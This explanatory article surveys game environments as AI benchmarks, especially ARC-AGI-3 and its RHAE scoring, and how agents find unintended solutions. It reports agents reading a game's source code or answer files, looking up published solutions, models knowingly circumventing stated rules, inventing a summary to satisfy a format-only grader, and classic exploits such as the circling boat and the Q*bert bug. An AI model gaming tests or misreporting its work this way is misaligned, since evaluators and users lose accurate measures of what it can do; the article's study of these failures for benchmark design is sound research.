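# Game environments as AI benchmarks: why unintended solutions are hard to prevent

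## What a game benchmark is made of

A game benchmark scores an AI system on how well it plays one or more games. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice from the chess and checkers programs of the 1950s through Atari video games to AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, and AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II. Most AI systems tested this way today are large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *SpeedrunBench* (2026), which tests how fast such models can finish video games, cites a recent milestone in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed Pokémon in 406.5 hours over two attempts.

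Designers want the score to measure an ability, such as planning ahead or working out unfamiliar rules. Several programs together produce that score, and a fault in any of them can change what it measures.

### Why researchers test with games

The usual alternative to a game benchmark is a fixed list of questions with known answers. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a report on a platform where language models play each other at chess, poker and the party game Werewolf, describes two problems with such lists. The best models now answer almost every question correctly, so their scores no longer separate them, and the questions may be in the models' training data. People or other models can judge free-form answers instead, but their judgments are subjective and noisy. A game produces a result, such as a win, a loss or a number of chips, that doesn't depend on anyone's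 opinion. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) makes a similar case for games, citing their "explicit rules, sequential interaction, and verifiable outcomes".

Games also allow repeated runs under controlled conditions. In the poker test, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues shuffled the decks in advance and had each pair of models play every sequence twice, with seats and cards swapped, so that a lucky deal helped both sides. The full tournament had 900,000 hands. People can also play the same games, which provides a human baseline for comparison.

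Gregory Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, gave another reason in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*. He said that a static question cannot test long-term planning, or whether a player keeps updating its understanding of the world as it acts.

Benchmarks use several kinds of games. In Atari-style tests, the agent sees the pixels of a simple arcade game and picks a joystick move. Text games describe the situation in words or short strings of symbols. Open-world games such as Minecraft offer a large map and many possible goals. In puzzle games with unknown rules, part of the task is to find out how the game works. *DiG-bench* (2026) does this in text. It gives the agent its level, lives, remaining steps and legal actions, and the agent has to discover the rest by playing.

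Two tests of the same game can measure different things if their interfaces differ. Luo and colleagues point out that a semantic interface, which offers meaningful commands, gives a language model support that an agent using a keyboard and mouse does not get.

### The game as a tuple

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, write a game environment, meaning the program that holds the game's state and applies its rules, as a tuple of four items:

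$$E = (O, A, T, R)$$

The observation space $O$ is everything the game can show the player, and the action space $A$ is every move the player can make. The transition function $T$ takes the current observation and an action and returns the next observation. The reward function $R$ takes the same inputs and returns a number that measures how well the player is doing at the task.

This is a simplification, since most games store information they don't show the player, such as an opponent's cards in poker. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the fuller textbook form, a partially observable Markov decision process, in which actions change a hidden state and a separate function determines what the player sees of it. The short form is enough for most purposes, as long as one remembers that the hidden state is stored in a computer's memory.

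ARC Prize's developer documentation includes a small game that shows what happens in one turn. Coloured blocks appear on a grid, and the player has to remove them all by clicking them.

1. The agent sends a RESET command. The game loads the first level and returns a frame, which is the picture on the grid written as numbers, together with the actions now available.
2. The agent chooses an action, in this case a click at a pair of coordinates.
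3. The game converts the coordinates into a position on the grid and looks for a block there. If it finds one, it removes it.
4. The game counts the blocks that remain. If there are none, the player has won the level and the next one loads.
5. The game returns a new frame and a status: not finished, won, or game over. The agent reads both and chooses again.

Steps 3 and 4 apply $T$, and the check in step 4 also supplies the success signal for $R$. That check is a single line of code that tests whether the number of blocks on the level equals zero. A person would describe the goal as clicking every block, but the program checks only the count, so anything that brings the count to zero wins the level.

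### Four layers of software

The game is one layer of a benchmark. The evaluation harness is the software that starts the game, carries messages between game and player, enforces limits and records the score. Inside it sits the scoring code, which decides whether the player did the task and how well; it deserves separate treatment because so much depends on it. The last layer is the player, which consists of a model and its agent scaffold, the software that gives the model memory, tools and prompts. The chess test in Game Arena has a simple version of each:

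| Layer | In the chess test |
|---|---|
| Game environment | Holds the position and enforces the rules of chess |
| Evaluation harness | Sends the position and move history as text, passes the reply back, handles retries |
| Scoring code | Turns wins, draws and losses into ratings |
| Model and agent scaffold | A model behind a public interface, with no added tools |

Small decisions in the evaluation harness affect the result. This harness does not list the legal moves. When a model proposes an illegal move, the harness reports only that the move is invalid, and after four failed attempts the model loses the game. The rating therefore partly reflects how well a model keeps track of the board. If the harness listed the legal moves, the rating would depend more on how well the model chooses between them.

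Scoring code can also check different things. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, which calls this layer the grader, separates the transcript (the record of everything an agent wrote and did in one run) from the outcome (the final state of the environment). If a flight-booking agent ends its transcript by announcing a successful booking but the airline's database holds no reservation, a grader that checks only the announcement will pass the agent.

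Sources use the word "harness" for two different layers. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) began after a researcher heard many conflicting explanations of "harness" and "scaffold" at a conference. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use "harness" for the software that connects the game and the model. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) says in *ARC-AGI-3* that its official leaderboard "will not use a harness". There the word means an agent scaffold, since software still has to run the games and record the scores. Using "evaluation harness" for the testing side and "agent scaffold" for the player's side avoids the confusion.

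### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released in March 2026. Its two predecessors used static grid puzzles. In the new version the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, and has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on a chosen cell. Each key's effect varies from game to game.

Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The official prompt contains little more than the information that this is a game and the aim is to win. The designers left out letters, numbers and recognisable pictures, and they publish only a four-character code for each game so that its name gives no clues. In ls20, for example, the player carries a symbol and has to work out that it must match a target, that certain markers on the board transform it, and that energy is limited.

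Twenty-five of the games are public. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts 183 levels in them, six to ten per game. The foundation keeps the other 110 games hidden. It uses 55 to test companies' models over an outside connection and reserves 55 for its prize competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

About ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-3 game, and the ARC Prize Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. According to the foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the players had not seen the game before, had one attempt, and received the same information as the AI systems.

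Their results feed into the score, which goes by the name Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. For each level, let $h$ be the human baseline and $a$ the number of actions the agent took. The baseline is the upper median of the people who finished the level, ranked by how few actions they needed; if four people finished, it is the third-best count. The level score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

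and a level the agent does not finish scores zero. Because of the square, inefficiency is expensive. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline keeps only a quarter of the credit, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) stresses, and exploring blindly costs it dearly.

The score for a whole game is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on, since the early levels are easy. A second cap then applies. For a game with $n$ levels of which the agent finished the first $k$,

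$$E_{\text{game}} = \min\left(\frac{1+2+\dots+k}{1+2+\dots+n},\ \frac{1 \cdot S_1 + 2 \cdot S_2 + \dots + n \cdot S_n}{1+2+\dots+n}\right)$$

The benchmark score is the plain average over all games.

In an imaginary game with three levels, the human baseline is 10 actions on level 1 and 20 on level 2. An agent takes 10 actions on level 1 and 40 on level 2, and never finishes level 3. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0. The weighted average is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0) / 6, or 25%. The cap for finishing only levels 1 and 2 is (1 + 2) / 6, or 50%, so it doesn't lower the agent's score.

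If the agent had found a bug that finishes level 2 in 2 actions, the ratio $h/a$ would be 10, which the formula would cut to 1.15. The weighted average would rise to about 61%, and the second cap would reduce it to 50%. The bug would still have doubled the agent's score for the game. RHAE limits how much a single shortcut can add, but it is based only on action counts, and a level won through a bug earns at least as much as one won through insight.

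The published rules differ slightly on the first cap. The formula in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper squares the cap, which allows a level score of about 1.32, while ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets the maximum at 1.15. The example scores 50% either way. ARC Prize raised the cap from 1 in April 2026 because a player could beat the baseline comfortably on every level but one and still finish below 100%.

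Moves in the game count as actions, and so does restarting a level, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes. Reasoning and calls to outside tools do not count, so an agent can compute for an hour between two moves without lowering its RHAE.

### From pressing buttons to using tools

That last rule would have made little difference to the agents that learned Atari games. Such an agent was a neural network that took in pixels and output a joystick move. It could learn to exploit a quirk in the game, but only by playing, because it had no access to the game except through $O$ and $A$ and so could not open the file containing the game's code.

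A language model produces text, and an agent scaffold can turn text into almost any computer command. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex write and run programs, keep notes in files and issue commands to the operating system. Some can search the web as well. Roth and colleagues express the change by enlarging the action space:

$$A_{\text{total}} = A_{\text{game}} \cup A_{\text{tools}}$$

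In the experiments, the second set of actions contains eight simple file operations, including listing a folder, reading a file and writing to a file. An agent playing the word game Wordle can then either make a guess or open a file. Opening a file doesn't change the board, but it may change what the agent knows about the answer. The observation space also grows, because the agent can now see the contents of files.

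Much of agents' tool use is legitimate, and it greatly improves their scores. Zeng and colleagues ran four model configurations on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. The configurations scored between 1.2% and 20.2% without tools, and between 45.4% and 62.3% in ordinary coding scaffolds. The researchers' own scaffold, Schema, reached a top score of 99.2%. It has the model write a program that predicts the game's next frame, check that program against every move so far, and use it to search for a plan before making a real move. Simulated moves don't count against the agent under RHAE. This method is also close to what the benchmark was designed to measure, since the agent has to work out the rules before it can write them down.

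A command line that can run such a simulation can also open other files on the same machine. ARC Prize lets developers play the public games either over the internet, on its servers, or locally. Local play is faster, but it downloads the game's source code, including the levels and the check for winning, into an ordinary folder. An agent with file access can read that folder unless someone has blocked it. An agent with web access can also find answers in the 342 step-by-step recordings that ARC Prize has published of people playing the public games.

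## What counts as an unintended solution

An agent that copies one of those recordings and wins has met the game's condition for winning, so the score alone cannot show what is wrong with the result. Researchers call such behaviour specification gaming or reward hacking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines it as an action that the model's developers or users did not intend and that scores highly under the evaluation function, the rule that turns behaviour into a score.

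One of their tests illustrates both conditions. A model has to complete several tasks, each described in its own text file, but one of the files is empty. The scoring code checks only that every task has an answer in the right format, so a model that invents a summary of an article it has never seen will pass, although nobody wanted it to do that.

Some researchers use "reward hacking" only for exploits that a model learns during reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error with a numerical reward. Others use it for any exploitation of an evaluation function, whether during or after training. The broader sense is more useful here because benchmarks mostly test models that have finished training.

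### Testing the definition

Without the condition about the score, the definition would include every odd thing an agent does. *Kepler* (Wu, 2026), a report on an agent scaffold for ARC-AGI-3, describes a series of runs in which the agents rewrote their own instruction file in all 26 workspaces. They deleted articles and other small words, which cut the file from 14,844 bytes to about 14,092. Nobody had requested or forbidden these edits, and shortening the instructions does not win levels.

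The condition excludes failed attempts, which some benchmarks count. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a test of agents that use tools, gives no credit for an answer that merely fits the visible checks, but logs the attempt. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of engineering tasks, also counts attempts that the agent later reversed or the system blocked. A failed attempt doesn't change the score, so it matters only for judging the model's conduct.

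Without the condition about intention, all good play would count as an unintended solution, since it scores highly too. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues refer to the intentions of the model's developers and users, but a company that wants a high place on a leaderboard may be content with a shortcut that the benchmark's designers would reject. For a benchmark, the standard therefore has to be what its designers intended. The ARC Prize Foundation states its intention in its official testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*. The foundation tries to give every test-taker, human or AI, the same procedure, so that nobody benefits from "additional information, context, strategy, or answers".

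Both conditions are therefore necessary but not enough, because "unintended" can mean either unforeseen or unwanted. In Wu's experiments, the planning program that came with the agent scaffold crashed every time an agent called it, and nobody noticed through five full rounds of testing. The agents wrote their own search programs and kept solving games. This workaround was unforeseen and scored well, but the agents still had to work out the rules and find a plan, and Wu says explicitly that it was not reward hacking.

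Another of Wu's agents looked around its folder, read all 2,172 lines of the game's source code, and scored 100. Its record looked better than an honest run's because it took fewer actions and made no wrong predictions. Wu had already cited the run as evidence that the scaffold worked. A clean rerun scored 46.91.

An unintended solution is a way of scoring well that the designers did not mean to allow and that bypasses the ability being tested. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is supposed to measure how efficiently a player learns an unfamiliar game on first contact. An agent that writes its own search program still has to learn the game, but an agent that reads the source code can skip that learning, so only the second has found an unintended solution.

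Evaluators can also remove the shortcut, as in Wu's rerun, and measure how much the score drops. A single rerun is weak evidence of the size of the effect. Luck could account for part of the 53-point drop, since Wu reports that the same model's score on another game rose from 47.6 to 100 when it played again under the same configuration. Repeated runs with and without the shortcut would give a more reliable estimate.

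### Memorisation, overfitting and wrong goals

A score can mislead, or an agent can pursue the wrong thing, without any unintended solution in this sense.

A model's training data may include a game or its solution. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports a sign of this from the previous version of the benchmark. The foundation's prompt to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think did not name the benchmark or explain which number stood for which colour, yet the model used the correct colours in its reasoning. This is good evidence that its training data included puzzles of this kind, but not that it had memorised the hidden ones. A leak is any channel through which an agent gets information or access that the game interface was not meant to give. Memorisation is different because the agent does nothing improper during the run, so its transcript may look like honest play.

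Both problems can start when an agent discovers which game it is playing, because it can then look up the solution or try to remember it. To make both harder, Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, removed the game's real name and every reference to ARC from the agent's surroundings.

When developers overfit a system to a benchmark, they supply the ability that the system lacks. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper distinguishes two forms of this overfitting. In the first, developers prepare a system with knowledge of the exact games it will face. In the second, they train it on many similar games and write strategies for that type of game into the agent scaffold. To show that the first form works, the foundation published a scaffold that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions.

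The second form is harder to judge. Duke University researchers developed a scaffold around three public games. It raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but left it at 0% on a further one. The foundation concludes that such gains do not carry over to new games, although the first result shows that some do. In either form, the agent may choose every move by permitted means, but its score partly reflects the work of the people who prepared the agent.

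An agent can also learn the wrong goal even when the scoring has no flaw, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. For example, an agent trained on levels whose exit is always at the right-hand edge may learn to run right instead of looking for the exit. When a test level has its exit on the left, the agent runs right and correctly scores zero. If every test level also had its exit on the right, the agent would score well and the result would be misleading, but the fault would lie in the designers' choice of levels.

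### Hard cases

Many disputed cases depend on what the benchmark is supposed to measure, so the same act can be legitimate in one test and not in another.

| Case | Who would accept it, and why | Does the score still measure the ability? |
|---|---|---|
| A speedrunner (someone who races to finish a game) uses a glitch | Speedrunners whose rules allow glitches, because finding and performing one takes skill | Yes, if the test is of speed by any means; no, if it is of playing the game as designed |
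| A boat circles for points and never finishes the race | Developers of learning algorithms, because the agent maximised the score they set | Yes for maximising points; no for racing |
| An agent tries moves by brute force | Designers who rank agents only by levels finished, because every move is legal | No, if the test is of efficient learning |
| An agent restarts the game to get a cleaner run | Researchers who want to know whether it has found a good solution | Yes for the quality of the solution; no for learning on first contact |
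| An agent tests moves in a second copy of the game | Developers who regard the game program as one more tool | Partly: the agent may still work out the rules, but its exploration is free |
| An agent reads an answer file | People who hold that agents may do whatever the instructions do not forbid | No |
| An agent looks up a solution online | Users who want a job done by any available means | No, if the test is of discovery |

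Brute force was more rewarding in the 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3, before the scoring rules changed. The preview ranked agents by the number of levels they finished and used the number of actions only to break ties. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) gives the limit as 96,000 steps per game. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, the two best entries both searched widely to find a winning combination by chance, and the winner scored 12.58%.

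The released version squares the efficiency ratio, and the official test stops an agent once it has taken five times the human number of actions on a level. Brute force is still allowed, but an agent that finishes just before the cutoff earns only about 4% of the credit. The designers also required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. They exempted opening levels, which serve as tutorials, and random play solves the first level of ls20 once in 355 tries.

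In *Explore Before You Solve*, Liew (2026) argues that the public games fail to test exploration. By Liew's count, strategies that need no intelligence can reach all 25 games, ten of them in a single blind step. This objection would be serious if those strategies earned high scores, but in Liew's own experiments, random play and an agent without an exploration phase both scored zero. Reaching a game in Liew's sense therefore evidently earns little or nothing under RHAE.

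Brute-force search inside a simulation the agent wrote itself is easier to accept, since it works only if the agent has learned the rules. One of Wu's agents reported trying about 410 million configurations for the last level of a game. It found no solution because its simulation lacked a rule about how moving objects deflect.

A second copy of the real game does not have this limitation, since it already contains the correct rules. The agent can test a move in the copy without it counting as an action, which undermines a score based on how many actions the agent uses to explore. ARC Prize's competition service does not allow the same game to be started twice. Rodionov's local set-up once allowed this, but the current version blocks it.

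Researchers treat restarts differently. Rodionov forbids an agent to restart the whole game for a better result, but does not object when an agent finds the reset command and uses it on a level it has already played. Wu's scaffold, by design, has the agent learn a game and then write down a sequence of actions for each level, which a separate program carries out from the start. The scored levels in Wu's best set of runs took 7,292 actions, while the full records contain at least 13,688. Wu discloses this and warns readers not to take the score of 100 as a measure of how well the agent learns a game on first contact.

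The people who provided the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 could reset the current level at any time, and some did so after finding a solution, to finish more efficiently. But they had only one attempt at the game and could not return to a level they had finished. Treating agents the same way would mean letting them reset a level but not restart the whole game.

*OWE-Bench* allows an agent to reuse published methods and code but counts returning a stored public answer as an exploit. The ARC Prize Foundation disables web search when it tests companies' models, because a search could expose the hidden games, but it lets outside teams submit systems that use the internet. Looking up solutions does more damage on the public games, since their solutions are already online.

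*Reward Hacking Benchmark* sorts exploits by what the agent does. Its categories include leakage (getting answers from information next to the task, such as by reading an answer file), tampering (changing the code or data that the evaluation relies on) and special-casing (fitting the output to checks the agent can see or guess). The glitch and the circling boat fit none of these three because they involve only ordinary moves inside the game. They also cause the most disagreement.

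### Exploits as skill

Video game players have argued over exploits for decades. Defenders say that the rules of a game are whatever the program permits, that any player who knows about an exploit can use it, and that some exploits take long practice. Game communities have come to accept a few. Designers did not foresee rocket jumping, in which a player uses the blast of a weapon to leap higher, but it is now a standard move.

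Most players and game companies regard exploiting as cheating. They argue that it gives an unfair advantage and goes against the spirit of the game, even when no written rule forbids it. Companies that run online games usually prohibit exploits and often ban players who use them. Many speedrunning communities compromise by keeping separate rankings for runs with and without glitches.

AI researchers have a similar disagreement. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a Google DeepMind post, describes a robot arm that was supposed to put a red block on top of a blue one. Researchers rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it turned the block over instead of stacking it. This is a good sign for someone who develops learning algorithms, because the algorithm found a new way to reach the objective, but it is a failure for someone who wants stacked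 blocks. Krakovna and colleagues blame the failure on the person who specified the task, not on the algorithm.

In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) place the flipped block on a spectrum with Move 37, a famous move by AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, and say that there is no objective way to tell desirable surprises from undesirable ones. Move 37 was certainly surprising too. David Silver of DeepMind, whom they quote, recalls that Go players thought the operator had made a mistake. But AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win at Go by legal moves, and Move 37 helped it do so, whereas the height of the block was only a stand-in for the real aim, stacking. If designers have stated an aim beyond the score, one can check a strange solution against it, but otherwise whether the solution is desirable remains a matter of opinion.

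Both views can therefore be right about the same run. Circling for points shows that the boat's learning algorithm is effective, but also that the score is a poor measure of racing. The algorithm's effectiveness doesn't justify reporting that score as racing ability. ARC-AGI-3 takes a middle course by using caps in RHAE to limit the credit for an exploit inside a game without cancelling it.

### The problem of intent

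A solution counts as unintended if the designers did not intend it, whether or not the agent meant to cheat. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that collected points in the dungeon game NetHack by killing monsters on the early levels instead of pursuing the goal of the game. These agents "did not know that this behavior was undesirable" and were only maximising the feedback they received. It makes more sense to ask whether a language model meant to cheat, because it can read instructions and may recognise what the designers want.

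It is still hard to say what counts as an unintended solution. In their experiments with games such as Wordle, Roth and colleagues plant answer files and bugs, and count a hack whenever an agent opens the file or triggers the bug. They concede that an agent may open a file out of curiosity, and that a weaker model may trigger a bug by accident. In their version of Minesweeper, for example, a careless player could easily reveal the same square twice, which discloses where the mines are. The main instructions also do not specify whether the agent may read other files. Wu says the agent that read its game's source code did what a competent engineer does in an unfamiliar directory.

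Roth and colleagues give two reasons to think many hacks are deliberate. Some models acknowledge the rules in their written reasoning and then try to get around them, and a model that has hacked once almost always does so again. The repetition makes chance unlikely, but an agent that believed it was allowed to read the file would also keep reading it, so the written reasoning is better evidence where it exists.

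Models reveal very different amounts of their reasoning, so *OWE-Bench* relies on their actions. It counts an exploit attempt only if the agent's commands make the purpose clear, such as editing the program that collects the measurements. Written reasoning may support that finding but is never required. Its reviewers excluded eleven borderline cases, including one in which an agent briefly edited a local build script. This standard protects agents from false accusations, but it misses some that cheated by ambiguous means.

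Unclear instructions also make it harder to tell whether a model exploited a task or misunderstood it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues admit that some of their tasks may leave a model unsure what the correct behaviour is, but reply that in most of their tests at least one model rarely took the shortcut. This shows that a model can work out what was intended, but other models may still have taken the shortcut because they misunderstood the instructions.

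An evaluator can decide whether a score is valid without knowing the agent's intent. If an agent reads the Wordle answer in a file, the run should not count, whether it found the file by accident or went looking for it, because it has not shown that it can deduce the word. Calling the model dishonest also requires evidence that it acted on purpose.

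## Flaws in the game's own rules, scoring and code

An agent can find an unintended solution through ordinary moves, without opening a file or searching the web, if the game itself has a flaw. The score may reward something other than the goal, the program may do something its designers don't know about, or the game may follow a pattern that makes the tested skill unnecessary.

Most of the well-known cases are several years old and involve agents that learned a single game by playing it repeatedly. Researchers have since tested language models on games with similar flaws, without training them on those games first.

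### Points that stand in for the goal

Players of CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, usually try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play for those points. It found a lagoon and circled there, timing its turns to hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet on average it scored 20 percent more than human players. The researchers had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games, assuming that the score would reflect success in the race.

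Whether circling pays depends on how long the run lasts. Suppose that a boat earns $F$ points in total by finishing the course, which ends the run, and $p$ points for each circuit of the lagoon, which takes $\tau$ seconds. In a run that can last $T$ seconds, circling earns more than finishing when

$$\frac{pT}{\tau} > F, \quad\text{or}\quad T > \frac{F\tau}{p}$$

As a hypothetical example, if a circuit took 10 seconds and earned 30 points, and the whole course were worth 600, circling would score more than finishing in any run longer than 200 seconds. A 300-point bonus for finishing would raise that threshold to 300 seconds. Without a time limit, no fixed bonus would remove the problem, but counting each target only once would.

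Krakovna and colleagues blame the circling on badly designed reward shaping, which means giving an agent small rewards on the way to the goal to help it learn. Shaping can change which strategy is best unless it is "potential-based", meaning that the designer gives every state $s$ a value $\Phi(s)$, such as the distance covered along the course, and rewards the agent for changes in that value. An agent that moves from $s$ to $s'$ earns $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, ignoring the discount that learning algorithms usually apply to later rewards. A boat that circles back to its starting point therefore earns no net reward from shaping.

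ARC-AGI-3 avoids this problem more simply. It has no points to collect, it credits each level only once, and extra actions can only lower an agent's RHAE.

OpenAI suggested other remedies in 2016, including learning from human demonstrations and having people rate the agent's play. An agent that learns from demonstrations imitates how people play, so nobody has to specify a reward. Developers can use people's ratings to train a reward function that replaces the game's score, but later experiments showed that learned reward functions can have the same flaw. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues that trained agents on Atari games with such functions. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to climb a ladder to reach a key. The learned function rewarded it for getting close, so it stayed on the top rung and never took the key. In Private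 Eye, the agent moved left and right below a suspect's window, which earned it learned reward but no points in the game.

### Behaviour the designers did not know about

A score that is a sensible measure of the goal can still fail because of a bug in the program. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy to train neural networks on eight Atari games. This method makes 798 copies of a network, alters each at random, lets them all play, averages the 50 best into a new network, and repeats the cycle.

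In Q\*bert, where the player hops between platforms, a network trained by Chrabaszcz and colleagues finished the first level and kept jumping, apparently at random. The platforms began to blink, the second level never started, and the score climbed to almost a million. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' first-hand accounts, reports a previous best of around 24,000. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain the bug, and even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about it.

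The network did not trigger the bug reliably. It got a low score in 22 of its 30 evaluation games but averaged about 263,000. Two other training runs with the same method produced networks that averaged about 17,000 and 5,000. The highest average therefore mostly reflects how often the bug appeared rather than how well the network played Q\*bert.

The same method produced a second trick, in which the agent jumped off the platform so that an enemy would follow it and die. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the agent lost a life each time but earned enough points from the kill to gain a new one. Lehman and colleagues, who include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, write instead that the game failed to count the lost life. Under the first account, the program worked as written but the points were badly chosen, as in CoastRunners, while the second implies another bug.

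Physics simulators have similar flaws that agents can exploit. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes two teams of agents playing hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The hiders earned a reward while all of them were out of sight, and the seekers earned one when they could see a hider. Over many millions of games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place at the edge of the play area. The researchers expected the contest to end at this stage.

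After 380 million games, however, the seekers began to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't on the ground, so an agent that gripped the box under its feet could move the box too. The hiders eventually responded by locking every box before they built their shelter.

Baker and colleagues count this "box surfing" as one of six stages of strategy, but they also cite it as an example of agents exploiting "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment". The two descriptions are compatible. The seekers did find the hiders, so the result is a valid measure of winning this game, but it would be misleading as a measure of how well agents use tools in a world with realistic physics.

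Lehman and colleagues also describe a program that won because of a bug in its opponents' code. In 1997, students in a class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs that competed at five-in-a-row on an infinitely large board. One entry used an evolved neural network that could play on squares extremely far away. Its opponents stored the board in memory and enlarged it to fit each new move. When the network played a very distant square, they ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the match. Lehman and colleagues report "a lot of wins" but give no figures.

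The distant move was legal, and making a program forfeit when it crashes is a reasonable rule. The opponents crashed because their programmers had not expected anyone to play so far away. Krakovna and colleagues argue that exploited bugs generally come from incorrect assumptions like this one, often about details the designer never considered.

Old and heavily studied games contain such bugs too. *Go-Explore* (2019), which introduced a method for exploring difficult games, describes a little-known bug in Montezuma's Revenge that makes valuable gems keep appearing in a treasure room. In 51 of the 57 runs that solved the first level, the highest-scoring route used this bug. The researchers discarded those routes to avoid inflating the results.

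Bugs can also lower a score. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes a fault that appeared when an agent passed one million points in Montezuma's Revenge. The game's counter rolled over, and the software that runs Atari games for researchers counted the change as a penalty of a million points. No earlier agent had come close to that score, so nobody had noticed the fault. The researchers corrected the software, and their agent then beat the human record of 1.2 million.

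The designers of *ARC-AGI-3* use random play to check that chance rarely wins a level and to look for bugs. One million-step test checks for crashes, invalid frames and rare sequences of actions that the program handles wrongly. Such tests should catch flaws that are easy to reach, but they are less likely to catch one like the Q\*bert bug, which appears only after a player has finished a level in a particular way. A more purposeful search can do better. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used coding agents to find 219 flaws in ten agent benchmarks.

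### Patterns that make the skill unnecessary

A game can have sound scoring and no bugs and still fail to test what it should. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which simulated creatures had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers changed which objects were food from one generation to the next, so that each creature had to learn afresh. The best creatures had neural networks with almost no connections and ignored most of what they could sense. The experiment had always alternated food and poison, so a creature that ate one object and refused the next was always right. This strategy stopped working once the researchers randomised the order.

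In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The computer-controlled opponent follows the ball's height, so an agent can work out where the ball is by watching the opponent's paddle. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reported that trained agents do this. They pursue the right goal, returning the ball, but use a cue that is reliable only against this opponent.

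A recording of such an agent looks like good play, so the problem is harder to notice than a boat going in circles. Researchers have tried to detect it with heat maps that show which parts of the screen affect an agent's choices. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), a Pong agent that won more than 95% of its games seemed to attend to little besides its own paddle. The paper concludes that the agent had overfit to an opponent that always behaves the same way. Heat maps of later agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, which would suggest they were playing properly.

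Changing the game gives clearer evidence. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, altered the memory of running Atari games. In their version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stays still whenever the ball travels towards the agent. This should make the game no harder for a player who watches the ball, but agents that rely on the opponent's paddle as a cue perform worse.

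A lower score on an altered game could simply mean the new version is harder. To rule this out, Blüml and colleagues also tested people on 15 games and a variation of each. The participants practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the variation for 15 minutes each. They did clearly better on the variation in 13 games, slightly worse in one, and notably worse only in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. IMPALA, the pixel-based learning algorithm least affected by the changes, still lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games.

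Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned shortcuts across the games. The evidence is strongest in Pong, where the change removes one identified cue. In other games, an agent may fail just because the screen looks unfamiliar. Agents that received a list of objects instead of pixels were barely affected by colour changes but still did much worse after most gameplay changes, so unfamiliar colours account for only part of the problem.

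### Language models in flawed games

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built small games with deliberate flaws, each on a grid of at most ten by ten cells. The agent receives a visible reward, while a hidden performance function measures how well it does what the designers want. Where the two differ, an agent can earn a high reward by behaving badly. The researchers tested two learning agents, and both did well on the visible reward and badly on the hidden function. They had expected this result because neither agent could take the hidden function into account.

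*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned these games into text. The model sees the grid as text characters, along with its last few observations and moves, and chooses whether to go up, down, left or right. The prompt tells it which character it controls, but does not explain the goal, the rewards or the other symbols. The researchers tested two OpenAI models and two versions of the Chinese model Qwen3-235B, all from 2025, across 100 runs of up to 50 steps each.

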